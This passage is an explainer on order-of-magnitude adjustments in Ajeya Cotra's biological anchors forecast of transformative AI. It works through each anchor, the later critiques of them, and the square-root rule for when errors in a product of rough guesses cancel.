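# Order-of-magnitude adjustments in compute-based AI forecasts, and whether their errors cancel

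## What does it mean to adjust a compute estimate by orders of magnitude?

In a compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI), a forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to build some very capable system and how fast affordable computation is growing, then finds the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. The required amount is hard to estimate because nobody has built the system yet. The forecaster therefore starts from an anchor, a quantity that can be at least roughly measured, such as the computation a human brain does, and multiplies it by corrections for the ways in which a machine might differ from a brain. Each correction can be anywhere from a factor of ten to a factor of a few thousand, and is partly a guess. A common defence of this practice is that the errors in these guesses will roughly cancel.

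Ajeya Cotra (2020) produced the best-known forecast of this type, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Earlier forecasters had used a simpler method. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of Cotra's report on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power in 1988, extrapolated the growth of computers, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. The hardware arrived slightly early, in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that forecasters in this older tradition underestimated what it takes to find the right program once a big enough computer exists. She added an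 estimate of this to her forecast, which introduced many new corrections.

### Counting in factors of ten

Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP per second. Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that runs at about 1e17 FLOP/s, where 1e17 means a 1 followed by 17 zeros. If it ran at full speed for 1e7 seconds, just under four months, it would do 1e17 × 1e7 = 1e24 FLOP.

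These forecasters mostly want to know training compute, the total FLOP used to train an AI model. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language summary of Cotra's method, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. The model makes a guess, receives the right answer, and changes its internal wiring a little, millions of times. This repetition makes training take far more compute than using the finished model once. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP.

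An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000. Counting in OOM means using base-ten logarithms. A number's base-ten logarithm is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1e24 is 24. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, which is why the 17 and the 7 in the supercomputer example came to 24, and dividing subtracts them. Alexander calculates the cost of training this way. If human-level AI needs 1e33 FLOP, and a dollar in 2020 bought about 1e17 FLOP, the exponent of the cost is 33 − 17 = 16, which gives $1e16, or ten quadrillion dollars. Factors between powers of ten are fractional numbers of OOM. A doubling is about 0.3 OOM, and a factor of 30 is about 1.5.

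An adjustment is a positive or negative number of orders of magnitude (OOM). An adjustment of +2 multiplies the compute estimate by 100, and an adjustment of −1 divides it by ten. A positive adjustment is a penalty because it raises the estimate and makes the forecast date later. The net adjustment is the sum of these signed numbers.

### From FLOP to a date

The research group Epoch AI splits Cotra's model into two questions: how much compute would it take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when could anybody afford that much? The compute that a developer can afford grows as chips get cheaper per FLOP and as budgets rise. Meanwhile researchers find better algorithms, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less compute than before. Multiplying physical compute by that gain gives effective compute, which has to reach the 2020 requirement. In symbols:

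effective compute in a given year = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

compute needed = anchor × adjustments

The forecast date is the year in which the two lines meet. Cotra used that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and explained to Filan why the two could differ. Transformative AI could come earlier if a collection of specialised models transforms the economy before anyone can afford the single big model. It could come later if the compute is available but suitable training data is not.

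Growth rates are also expressed in OOMs, so an adjustment to a compute estimate converts directly into time. In one estimate from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, the dollar cost of training compute rose by 0.49 OOM a year between 2009 and 2022, roughly tripling every year. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years, that compute prices halve about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these trends add up to about 0.4 OOM a year, so each OOM of adjustment moves the forecast date by roughly two and a half years. Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Once budgets reach that cap and grow only as fast as GDP, each OOM moves the date by about four years.

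### The claim that it all evens out

Alexander gave his version of the defence when discussing one of Cotra's odder steps, her use of the human genome as an anchor. She took the genome's size, about 7.5e8 bytes, as a guess at how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) a transformative model would need, and worked out the training compute from there. Alexander objected that genome size is a poor guide to ability, since the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours, and that most of the human genome has to do with things like the shape of kidney tubules. He thought Cotra would answer that she was working in orders of magnitude, that each oddity throws the estimate off by only a few of them, and that "probably they all even out".

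This reply is Alexander's guess, not something Cotra wrote, and he offered it only about the genome anchor. Cotra's own treatment of that step is more careful. She centred her range on 7.5e8 without trying to work out which way to shift it, allowed about 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side, and added in a footnote that a fuller treatment would probably involve asking what fraction of the genome matters for brain development. Leaving the centre alone implicitly assumes that the missing corrections are about as likely to raise it as to lower it, but the 3 OOM on either side allow for that assumption to be badly wrong.

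She came closer to the imagined reply with another anchor, the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons evolved. She saw a reason to lower the figure, because she believed researchers could be more efficient than evolution, and a reason to raise it, because she suspected she had undercounted evolution's computation. She left it unchanged and called this an "easy fudge".

A doubtful step worth 2 or 3 OOM can shift the forecast by years, but the defence has some intuitive appeal because the step looks small next to the model's full range. Cotra told Filan that her model's answer for the compute required spans about 22 OOM. At the conversion rates above, though, 3 OOM is equivalent to eight to twelve years, and Cotra's median date was only 32 years away when she wrote.

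### Offsetting adjustments and cancelling errors

"Even out" could refer to the adjustments themselves or to the mistakes in them. An invented example helps to keep these apart.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a base of 1e24 FLOP and applies adjustments of +1, +3 and −2 OOM. (These numbers are made up, and the base matches Cotra's raw figure for the computation in a human lifetime only by coincidence.) The net adjustment is 1 + 3 − 2 = +2 OOM, so the central estimate is 1e26 FLOP. At 2020 prices, the adjustments raise the cost of the compute from $10 million to $1 billion.

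Adjustments offset when the positive and negative ones add up to a small net change, as the +3 and −2 mostly do in the example. Errors cancel when one guess is too high and another is too low. The log error of a guess is the guess minus the true value, in OOM, so a forecaster who guesses +3 when the true value is +2 has a log error of +1. Readers can check whether adjustments offset by adding up the column, but checking whether errors cancel requires the true values, which nobody has when the forecast comes out. The table assumes the base is exactly right and compares the three guesses from the example with two possible sets of true values.

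| | Guess | Truth, case A | Log error, case A | Truth, case B | Log error, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adjustment | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Second adjustment | +3 | +2 | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| Third adjustment | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Net | +2 | +2 | 0 | +5 | −3 |
| Compute needed (FLOP) | 1e26 | 1e26 | | 1e29 | |

Suppose a forecaster multiplies three adjustments together to estimate compute. If one is too high by a factor of ten, another is too low by a factor of ten, and the third is right, the errors cancel and the estimate is correct. If all three are too low by a factor of ten, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. The forecaster's worksheet is the same in both cases because only the true values differ.

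Errors can cancel even when the adjustments all have the same sign, because the sign of each error depends on the true value as well as the adjustment. Suppose a forecaster makes adjustments of +1, +3 and +2 orders of magnitude, for a net of +6. If the true values are all +2, the errors are −1, +1 and 0, which sum to zero.

For the same reason, a small net adjustment can make an estimate seem more certain than it is. Adjustments of +3 and −3 OOM sum to zero, so the result equals the anchor even though it depends on two uncertain guesses. Cotra's estimate of the size of a transformative model, 1 OOM above the human brain, is a mild example. She told Filan that it combined a reduction of about 1 OOM with a penalty of about 2 OOM.

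The defence works only if the errors cancel. Alexander's complaint about the genome anchor was that the step might be wrong, and adding up pluses and minuses does not answer that. Elsewhere in the same review, he came close to stating this condition when he wrote that the range for the brain's computing power was wide enough "as long as the unknown unknowns aren't all in the same direction". Four years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he checked the forecast against data from 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had badly underestimated algorithmic progress and that a few smaller errors had pushed the same way. Some critics had suspected the algorithmic figure well before then, but it took the data to confirm their suspicion.

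### Saying in advance how wrong a guess might be

A forecaster can estimate how far off a guess is likely to be before the true value is known. Every figure in the invented example is a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. A median alone doesn't show how uncertain the guess is.

An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the truth, with a 10% chance that the truth lies below the range and a 10% chance that it lies above. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median date was therefore 2052, and her 80% interval ran from 2031 to some time after 2100.

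The spread of a guess is the standard deviation of its log error, in OOM, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. If the log error follows a bell curve, the truth lies within one spread of the median about two-thirds of the time, and the 80% interval extends about 1.28 spreads in each direction. So a guess with a spread of 1 OOM has an 80% interval from about one-nineteenth of the median to 19 times the median.

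Some of the spreads in Cotra's report are much wider than that. One anchor starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. Cotra applied a correction to it with a median of about 3 OOM, a factor of 1,000, and a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. A correction one standard deviation above the median would be a factor of about 100 million.

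## Which adjustments did the biological anchors report make, and how were they chosen?

Cotra's report contains six estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Epoch AI breaks each estimate into three steps: start from a biological quantity, adjust it using evidence from machine learning and some intuition, then decide how much weight to give the result. Cotra's weights ranged from 5% to 30%. A few of her adjustments rest on measurements, but more rest on analogies, and she described some as rough.

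| Estimate | Biological starting point | Adjustments | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain over 32 years, 1e24 FLOP | +3 OOM, then a cut worth about +1 | 1e28 |
| Short horizon | One brain, 1e15 FLOP/s | +1 OOM for model size, then a training formula | 1e31 |
| Genome | One brain, plus 7.5e8 bytes of genome | The same, with far fewer parameters | 3e33 |
| Medium horizon | One brain, 1e15 FLOP/s | +1 OOM for model size, then a training formula | 3e34 |
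| Long horizon | One brain, 1e15 FLOP/s | +1 OOM for model size, then a training formula | 1e38 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons, 1e41 FLOP | 0 | 1e41 |

### How much a brain computes

Five of the six estimates depend on the computing speed of a human brain. Cotra took this figure from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report by a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software.

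Carlsmith put the most trust in counting the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's signalling. A brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (the connections between neurons), and each one fires between once every ten seconds and about once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate each firing, the total is between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked this range in two main ways. He took the compute that artificial networks use to partly imitate parts of the visual system and scaled it up to a whole brain, which gave weak evidence that the range was not much too low. He also used the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit, because physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information.

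He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave a probability of under 10% that it takes more than 1e21. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, and a cleverer program might need less. He noted that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. So Cotra's starting point was uncertain by about 2 OOM on either side before she adjusted anything.

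### The penalty for being less efficient than a brain

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need somewhat more compute to run than a brain does. She centred her estimate on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, 1 OOM above Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, whatever the speed of its hardware.

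Part of the case for a penalty came from Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisors, who had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Cotra summarised the gap as 1 to 3 OOM in the energy that devices use while running, and 3 to 5 OOM in the cost of making them. She thought the compute for running a model was more like running energy, which pointed to the smaller penalty. The penalty of about 2 OOM that she described to Filan is in the middle of the 1 to 3 OOM range, and her reduction of about 1 OOM brought the net figure to +1.

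This is a loose analogy, since a device can waste energy without doing any more arithmetic. The size of the gap also depends heavily on what one measures. Solar cells convert sunlight a little more efficiently than leaves do, but they take roughly 10,000 times as long to recover the energy used to make them. For flight, the research group AI Impacts (2020) found that the most efficient animal travels about 200 times as far per unit of energy as the most efficient machine. The gap shrinks to less than a factor of ten when the comparison also counts the mass being moved, according to AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* One could therefore use the same animals and machines to defend a penalty of 2 OOM or one of less than 1 OOM.

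Cotra also compared AI models with animals. Her estimates implied that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do. She argued that if she had set the requirement 10 OOM too low, those models should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly, and if she had set it 10 OOM too high, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. This comparison is reasonable for ruling out enormous errors, but it cannot distinguish a penalty of +1 OOM from one of +3 or −1.

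Closer comparisons with animals do not show whether the adjustment should be positive or negative either. When a honeybee sorts small images into categories after seeing very few examples, its brain seems to use about 1,000 times as much compute as a machine-learning model of similar accuracy. Taken at face value, this would change Cotra's +1 to about −3. But the model was built for that one task, while the bee also has to fly, forage and find its way home, so the comparison probably overstates the machine's efficiency. The +1 is a defensible middle value, but there is little evidence for it.

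### From running a model to training one

To get from the compute for running a model to the compute for training it, Cotra had to estimate how much experience the model needs. She used one formula for the three neural network estimates and the genome estimate:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how much experience the model needs, on average, before it gets one useful piece of feedback.
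- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback that a model with P parameters needs.

In a worked example, Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Because α is below 1, the amount of feedback needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters increases the feedback needed by about 74%.

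Cotra derived P from F by making another adjustment. An ordinary neural network does about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. To guess how often a transformative model would process an input, she looked at how often synapses fire, how fast people speak, read and type, and how quickly they react, and settled on 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10, or 1 OOM. She used 1.5 OOM, a factor of about 30, because she expected researchers to keep the number of parameters down so that training would need less data. Dividing 1e16 by 30 gives about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

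For the medium-horizon estimate, H has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 3.2e4 seconds. Putting in the numbers gives:

- pieces of feedback: 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14
- training compute: 1e16 × 3.2e4 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

Cotra reports a median of about 3e34, which is lower than the product of the rounded medians by a factor of roughly seven. Her model multiplied whole probability distributions, and the rounded medians of several distributions need not multiply to the median of the result. The gap is about 0.8 OOM, or two years at two and a half years per OOM. Reproducing a forecast like this from its headline figures is likely to give mismatches of about that size.

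The constants were uncertain too. Later research on training suggested that the need for data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be about 1 rather than 0.8. Jacob Hilton calculated in a reply to nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that if transformative models turn out to be 100,000 times larger than the models of the time, training them would take ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated. The change of 0.2 in the exponent would then add one OOM, as much as the whole penalty for inefficiency.

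### The horizon length

The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. A model that answers customer service calls might learn from feedback on each call, which would make its horizon a few minutes at most. Cotra expected the actual horizon to be much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is ordinary English, which it can learn almost word by word.

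Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learned. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could design such an efficient training method by hand, and thought they would more likely have to train a model to develop its own way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have produced good learners by favouring animals that learned better over many generations. Since each generation lasted months or years, she took months or years as the "naive" default for H.

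She also had several reasons to think the horizon could be shorter. People can give a model immediate feedback on whether a step looks sensible, just as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth without waiting decades to see the results. Long tasks can often be broken into short steps, and skills learned over short periods may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty.

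No measurement could settle the effective horizon in 2020. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to skills that take decades to play out. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if the share is 20% and about 15 minutes if it is 80%. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth, and the two horizons differ by a factor of about 150,000.

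Cotra divided the range of horizon lengths into three bands of 3 OOM each, which she called somewhat arbitrary, and made a separate estimate for each band. The short band has a median horizon of 32 seconds and gives 1e31 FLOP. The medium band gives 3e34 FLOP. The long band has a median horizon of about a year and gives 1e38 FLOP. Moving from the short to the long band changes the result by 7 OOM, far more than the penalty for inefficiency does. Showing all three estimates was more honest than settling on one, but it left readers with a very wide range. Epoch AI later listed this wide range among the model's key weaknesses and attributed it to the large number of free variables.

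### Fewer parameters, from the genome

For the genome estimate, Cotra kept F at 1e16 and used horizons of 1 to 32 subjective years. She replaced the 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, one for each byte of the human genome. Fewer parameters require less feedback, so the median is 3e33 FLOP, about 4.5 OOM below the long-horizon estimate.

Cotra had serious doubts about this step, because such a model would use each parameter millions of times more heavily than ordinary networks do, and nobody knew how to design one. She also checked the idea against the example of mice, which have about as much genetic information as humans. If genome size determined the cost of meta-learning, researchers should have been able to spend about $2.25 million to train a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. They had tried various approaches without producing one. She estimated that training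 a model with a typical network's parameter count would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

This evidence affected the weight Cotra gave the genome estimate, which was 10%, but not the estimate's median. That is a sensible way to handle doubt about whether an anchor is relevant at all. But it also means that the median of 3e33 is derived from the genome's size on the assumption that the premise is true, with no correction for doubt about it.

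### The lifetime anchor and its penalty of 3 OOM

The lifetime anchor has the simplest arithmetic in the report. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. This is only ten times the compute that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and Cotra gave four reasons for placing the requirement well above it:

- Models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's Dota program on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on about 10,000.
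- A larger model costs more to run and also needs more data, so the penalty of 1 OOM on model size becomes about 2 OOM on training compute.
- Compute over a lifetime resembles the cost of making something more than the cost of running it, and Christiano had found a gap of 3 to 5 OOM in manufacturing costs.
- Babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough sense of faces, objects or the structure of language. Researchers would have to build this into a model or let the model learn it.

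Cotra wrote that she chose the median of about 3 OOM "somewhat arbitrarily". She based the spread of about 5 OOM on her views about algorithmic progress, and skewed the distribution towards higher values.

Three of these reasons come with numbers, which differ. The amount GPT-3 read would suggest an adjustment of about +2 orders of magnitude, and the amount AlphaStar played about +4. Doubling the model-size penalty gives +2, and the manufacturing comparison gives +3 to +5. A median of +3 is a fair summary if these figures all measure the same thing, but the data figures are hard to convert into compute. AlphaStar practised for 10,000 lifetimes but used only a tenth of the compute of one human lifetime, because it was so much smaller than a brain.

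The reasons also overlap. For example, models may need more data partly because babies inherit knowledge that a model has to learn from scratch. Adding a separate adjustment for each reason would count some of the same shortfall twice, so Cotra was right to choose a single total. But all four reasons raise the estimate, and she gave no comparable list of ways a machine might learn more efficiently than a child. For instance, many copies of a model can practise at the same time and pool what they learn, although that mostly saves time and may not save any compute.

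### The cut against affordable compute

Adding 3 OOM to 1e24 gives a median of 1e27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion in 2020. The distribution was so wide that it also put substantial probability on amounts of compute that companies could already afford or had even used. Cotra took the fact that no company had yet trained a transformative model as strong evidence against the low end. AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million, and she reasoned that if ten or a hundred times as much compute could produce a model that transformed the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already.

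To apply this argument, she set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to about zero and left probabilities above 1e27 unchanged. In between, the share of the original probability she kept rose linearly with the logarithm of the requirement, reaching half at 1e25. She then rescaled each distribution to total 100%. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28. It also removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others.

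Cotra did not list this cut as an adjustment, but it has the same effect on the lifetime estimate as adding 1 OOM. It removes only low values, so it can only raise the median. It is better supported than the +3 OOM adjustment, because anyone could see that no transformative model existed in 2020. Its weak point is the assumption that companies would have noticed the opportunity and known how to use it. Cotra defined the requirement as the compute that would suffice if researchers had two to five years to find a suitable design. A company with enough hardware in mid-2020 could therefore still have needed several more years of work, so the absence of a transformative model is weaker evidence than it looks.

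### Counting the computation of evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra had to estimate how much computation animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. She rounded this period to 1e16 seconds. (It is closer to 2e16, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

Cotra then estimated how much computation was happening at a typical moment. About 1e21 nematodes (tiny worms) are alive today, and each one's nervous system performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP/s, for a total of about 1e25 FLOP/s. All living humans together perform a similar amount, 7e9 people × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 7e24 FLOP/s, but there were far fewer humans, or none, for nearly all of this period. She therefore assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, and that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time. Multiplying 1e16 seconds by 1e25 FLOP/s gives 1e41 FLOP.

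Each of these inputs is imprecise. Estimates of the nematode population alone range from 1e20 to 1e22. Cotra said she had not investigated the inputs thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them.

### Leaving the evolution figure alone

Researchers who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have some advantages over nature. They could probably simulate a much smaller population, because the number of worms in the soil depends on how many the soil can feed, not on how many it takes to evolve a better brain. They could also test directly for the abilities they want. Survival is a noisier test, since an animal with a slightly better brain may still get eaten. Cotra called such improvements relatively straightforward.

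AlphaStar is evidence that researchers could need far less compute than evolution used. Cotra estimates that its entire training run took less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. AlphaStar played StarCraft at a professional level, whereas the earliest animals with neurons were probably something like tiny jellyfish. StarCraft is a narrow task, so general intelligence might take much more compute, but it's still hard to believe that researchers would need as much as evolution did.

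Other corrections could raise the estimate. Cotra's sum leaves out the forerunners of true neurons, and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nervous system. She did not quantify either correction, or the reductions from smaller populations and cleaner tests. She left the figure at 1e41 as an "easy fudge" to make up for what she might have missed.

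Two unmeasured corrections cancel only if they are about the same size, and Cotra gives no reason to think that these are. The missing DNA and early neurons affect how much computation evolution performed, while smaller populations and better tests affect how much of it researchers would have to repeat. The median should have been 1e37 if researchers could save 5 OOM and Cotra had missed 1, but 1e45 if they could save 1 and she had missed 5.

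Cotra had other reasons for leaving the figure where it was. She wanted to keep the report simple, and she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that the requirement was higher than 1e41, and she wanted to give that possibility some weight in the estimate. A cut of several OOM would also put the evolution estimate below the long-horizon estimate of 1e38. That seemed odd to her, because the evolution anchor is meant for people who think our training methods are less efficient than assumed in the long-horizon estimate.

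The point about consistency is the best of these because it explains the purpose of the evolution estimate, which was to represent a pessimistic view of training methods. Subtracting all the plausible savings would have defeated that purpose. But this means 1e41 is closer to a deliberately high figure than to a best guess. Cotra's probabilities fit this reading, since she thought there was about a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She also gave the distribution a spread of about 5 OOM and skewed it towards lower values, which allows for the savings she had not counted. The fudge is therefore less harmful than it would be in a forecast that reported only a median.

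### Later attempts to estimate the evolution anchor

Several critics have since tried to improve on the 1e41 estimate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their objections and adds new estimates. Many of the critics pointed out that Cotra had counted animals' brains but not their environment. Animals need an environment to learn from and compete in, so re-running evolution would require simulating that too.

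The compute needed to simulate the environment depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulation has to be. In the table that Ahuja and Schmidt compiled, Nuño Sempere's figure for the environment is too small to change the total of 1e41 FLOP. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take 1e60 FLOP. Ege Erdil estimated 1e45 FLOP from the energy that Earth has received from the Sun. Erdil also suggested adding up to 6 orders of magnitude for luck. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers to study their history, so Earth's history may have been unusually favourable, and a second attempt might take far longer.

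Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's energy figure was too high because it assumed the most efficient computation that physics allows. Using the efficiency of a human brain instead, they got 6e40 FLOP, and using that of the whole human body, they got 2e40. They described both as conservative upper limits, since the average animal is probably less efficient than a human. Both results are within 1 OOM of Cotra's estimate of how much computation evolution did, which lends it some support because they used a different method. The results provide very little evidence about whether the fudge was right, because they don't measure how much of evolution's work researchers could skip.

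Jennifer Lin raised a more basic problem in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022). Evolution searched through some range of possible brain designs, and Lin pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a comparable range for a computer to search. If researchers picked a range that contained no suitable design, no amount of compute would find one. Ahuja and Schmidt recorded this as an upward correction of unknown size. The main downward correction in their table came from Marius Hobbhahn, who argued that evolutionary methods are inefficient compared with the ones researchers already use. Hobbhahn reduced the weight on the anchor to 3% but did not propose a lower compute estimate for it. None of the critics in the table estimated how much compute smaller populations or cleaner tests would save, so the downward half of Cotra's fudge remains unquantified.

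## When do the errors in a product of rough guesses cancel?

Cotra left her evolution figure alone because she could see one reason to raise it and another to lower it. The usual defence of rough adjustments relies instead on chance. A forecaster who makes several guesses will probably set some too high and some too low, so the errors will partly cancel. This is correct if the guesses are independent and not biased in one direction. But each extra guess still makes the typical total error larger, though by less than if every error were in the same direction.

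### The square-root rule

Suppose an estimate is the product of two factors. Its log error is the sum of the factors' log errors, e₁ and e₂. The square of the total error is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂²

Variance is the square of the spread. For an error that averages zero, it is also the average of the squared error, so the first term averages s₁² and the last averages s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads. The middle term is positive when both guesses miss on the same side and negative when they miss on opposite sides. If each error averages zero and neither gives any information about the other, these cases balance and the middle term averages zero. That leaves

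total variance = s₁² + s₂²

The argument extends to any number of factors. If there are n of them and all have the same spread s, then

total spread = s × √n

Only the middle term cancels. The squared terms are never negative, so every uncertain factor adds to the total spread, which cannot be smaller than the spread of the most uncertain factor. If the guesses tend to miss in the same direction, the middle term stays positive and the total spread is larger than the squared terms alone would give.

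The table applies the rule to factors with a typical error of 2x (a spread of 0.3 OOM) and of 10x (a spread of 1 OOM). The chances are calculated assuming that the log errors follow a bell curve.

| Number of factors | Total spread, factors off by 2x | Chance of landing within 10x | Total spread, factors off by 10x | Chance of landing within 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 OOM (2x) | over 99% | 1.0 OOM (10x) | 68% |
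| 2 | 0.43 OOM (2.7x) | 98% | 1.4 OOM (26x) | 52% |
| 5 | 0.67 OOM (4.7x) | 86% | 2.2 OOM (170x) | 35% |
| 10 | 0.95 OOM (9x) | 71% | 3.2 OOM (1,500x) | 25% |

Independent errors partly cancel. If five factors are each off by 2x, the product is typically off by 4.7x when the errors are independent, but it is 32x too high when all five are too high. A forecaster can multiply ten factors with independent 2x errors and still usually get the right order of magnitude. If five factors are each off by 10x, the product will usually miss by more than a factor of ten, even with cancellation.

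A second guess makes the product less accurate on average. Its error has an even chance of being in the opposite direction from the first, but an opposite error can overshoot. If the first guess is 1 OOM too high and the second is 3 OOM too low, the product is 2 OOM too low, which is a larger error than the first alone. When the two factors are equally uncertain, the second error brings the product closer to the truth only about 35% of the time.

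Cancellation would narrow Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The range is 4 OOM wide because it comes from multiplying the low ends of three narrower ranges (1, 1 and 2 OOM wide) and then the high ends, which assumes that no errors cancel. If the three ranges are 80% intervals with independent errors, the 80% interval for the product would be √(1² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 2.4 OOM wide, from about 6e13 to 2e16. Carlsmith did not describe his ranges this way, and he had doubts about the method, so the wider range is reasonable.

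### Adding spreads to the running example

In the invented example, adjustments of +1, +3 and −2 OOM turned a base of 1e24 FLOP into an estimate of 1e26. Suppose the forecaster now gives these adjustments spreads of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 OOM:

- total variance: 0.5² + 1.5² + 1² = 0.25 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.5
- total spread: √3.5 ≈ 1.87 OOM
- 80% interval: 1.28 × 1.87 ≈ 2.4 OOM on either side

The interval runs from about 4e23 to 2.5e28 FLOP, which would cost $4 million to $250 billion at 2020 prices. If each order of magnitude takes two and a half years, the forecast date could be six years earlier or later.

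The net adjustment of +2 OOM is smaller than the uncertainty on either side of it. There is about a 14% chance that the true net adjustment is negative, which would mean the unadjusted base was too high. Changing the −2 to +2 would raise the central estimate to 1e30 FLOP but leave the spread at 1.87 OOM.

### The most uncertain factor dominates

Because the rule squares each spread, wide spreads count for much more than narrow ones. For example, five factors with spreads of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2 OOM have variances of 0.09, 0.09, 0.25, 1 and 4. These add up to 5.43, so the total spread is 2.33 OOM. The factor with a spread of 2 accounts for 74% of the variance, the factor with a spread of 1 for 18%, and the other three together for 8%.

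Learning the exact values of the first four factors would reduce the total spread only from 2.33 to 2 OOM, while halving the spread of the last factor would reduce it to 1.56 OOM. An estimate built from many carefully researched factors can therefore seem more accurate than it is if it also includes one wild guess.

In Cotra's lifetime anchor, for example, the computing speed of the brain was uncertain by about 2 OOM on either side, and the penalty she applied had a spread of about 5 OOM. Even if the whole 2 OOM counts as a standard deviation, the total is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 OOM, and the penalty accounts for 86% of the variance. Carlsmith's work on the brain affects only the other 14%. The errors are also unlikely to cancel, because a 5 OOM error in the penalty would require an opposite error of about 5 OOM in the brain figure, which is improbable given Carlsmith's range.

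### Why textbooks recommend splitting a problem

The square-root rule seems to conflict with standard advice about Fermi estimates, which break a hard quantity into several easier ones and multiply them. Teachers often tell science and engineering students that using more pieces makes the answer more accurate.

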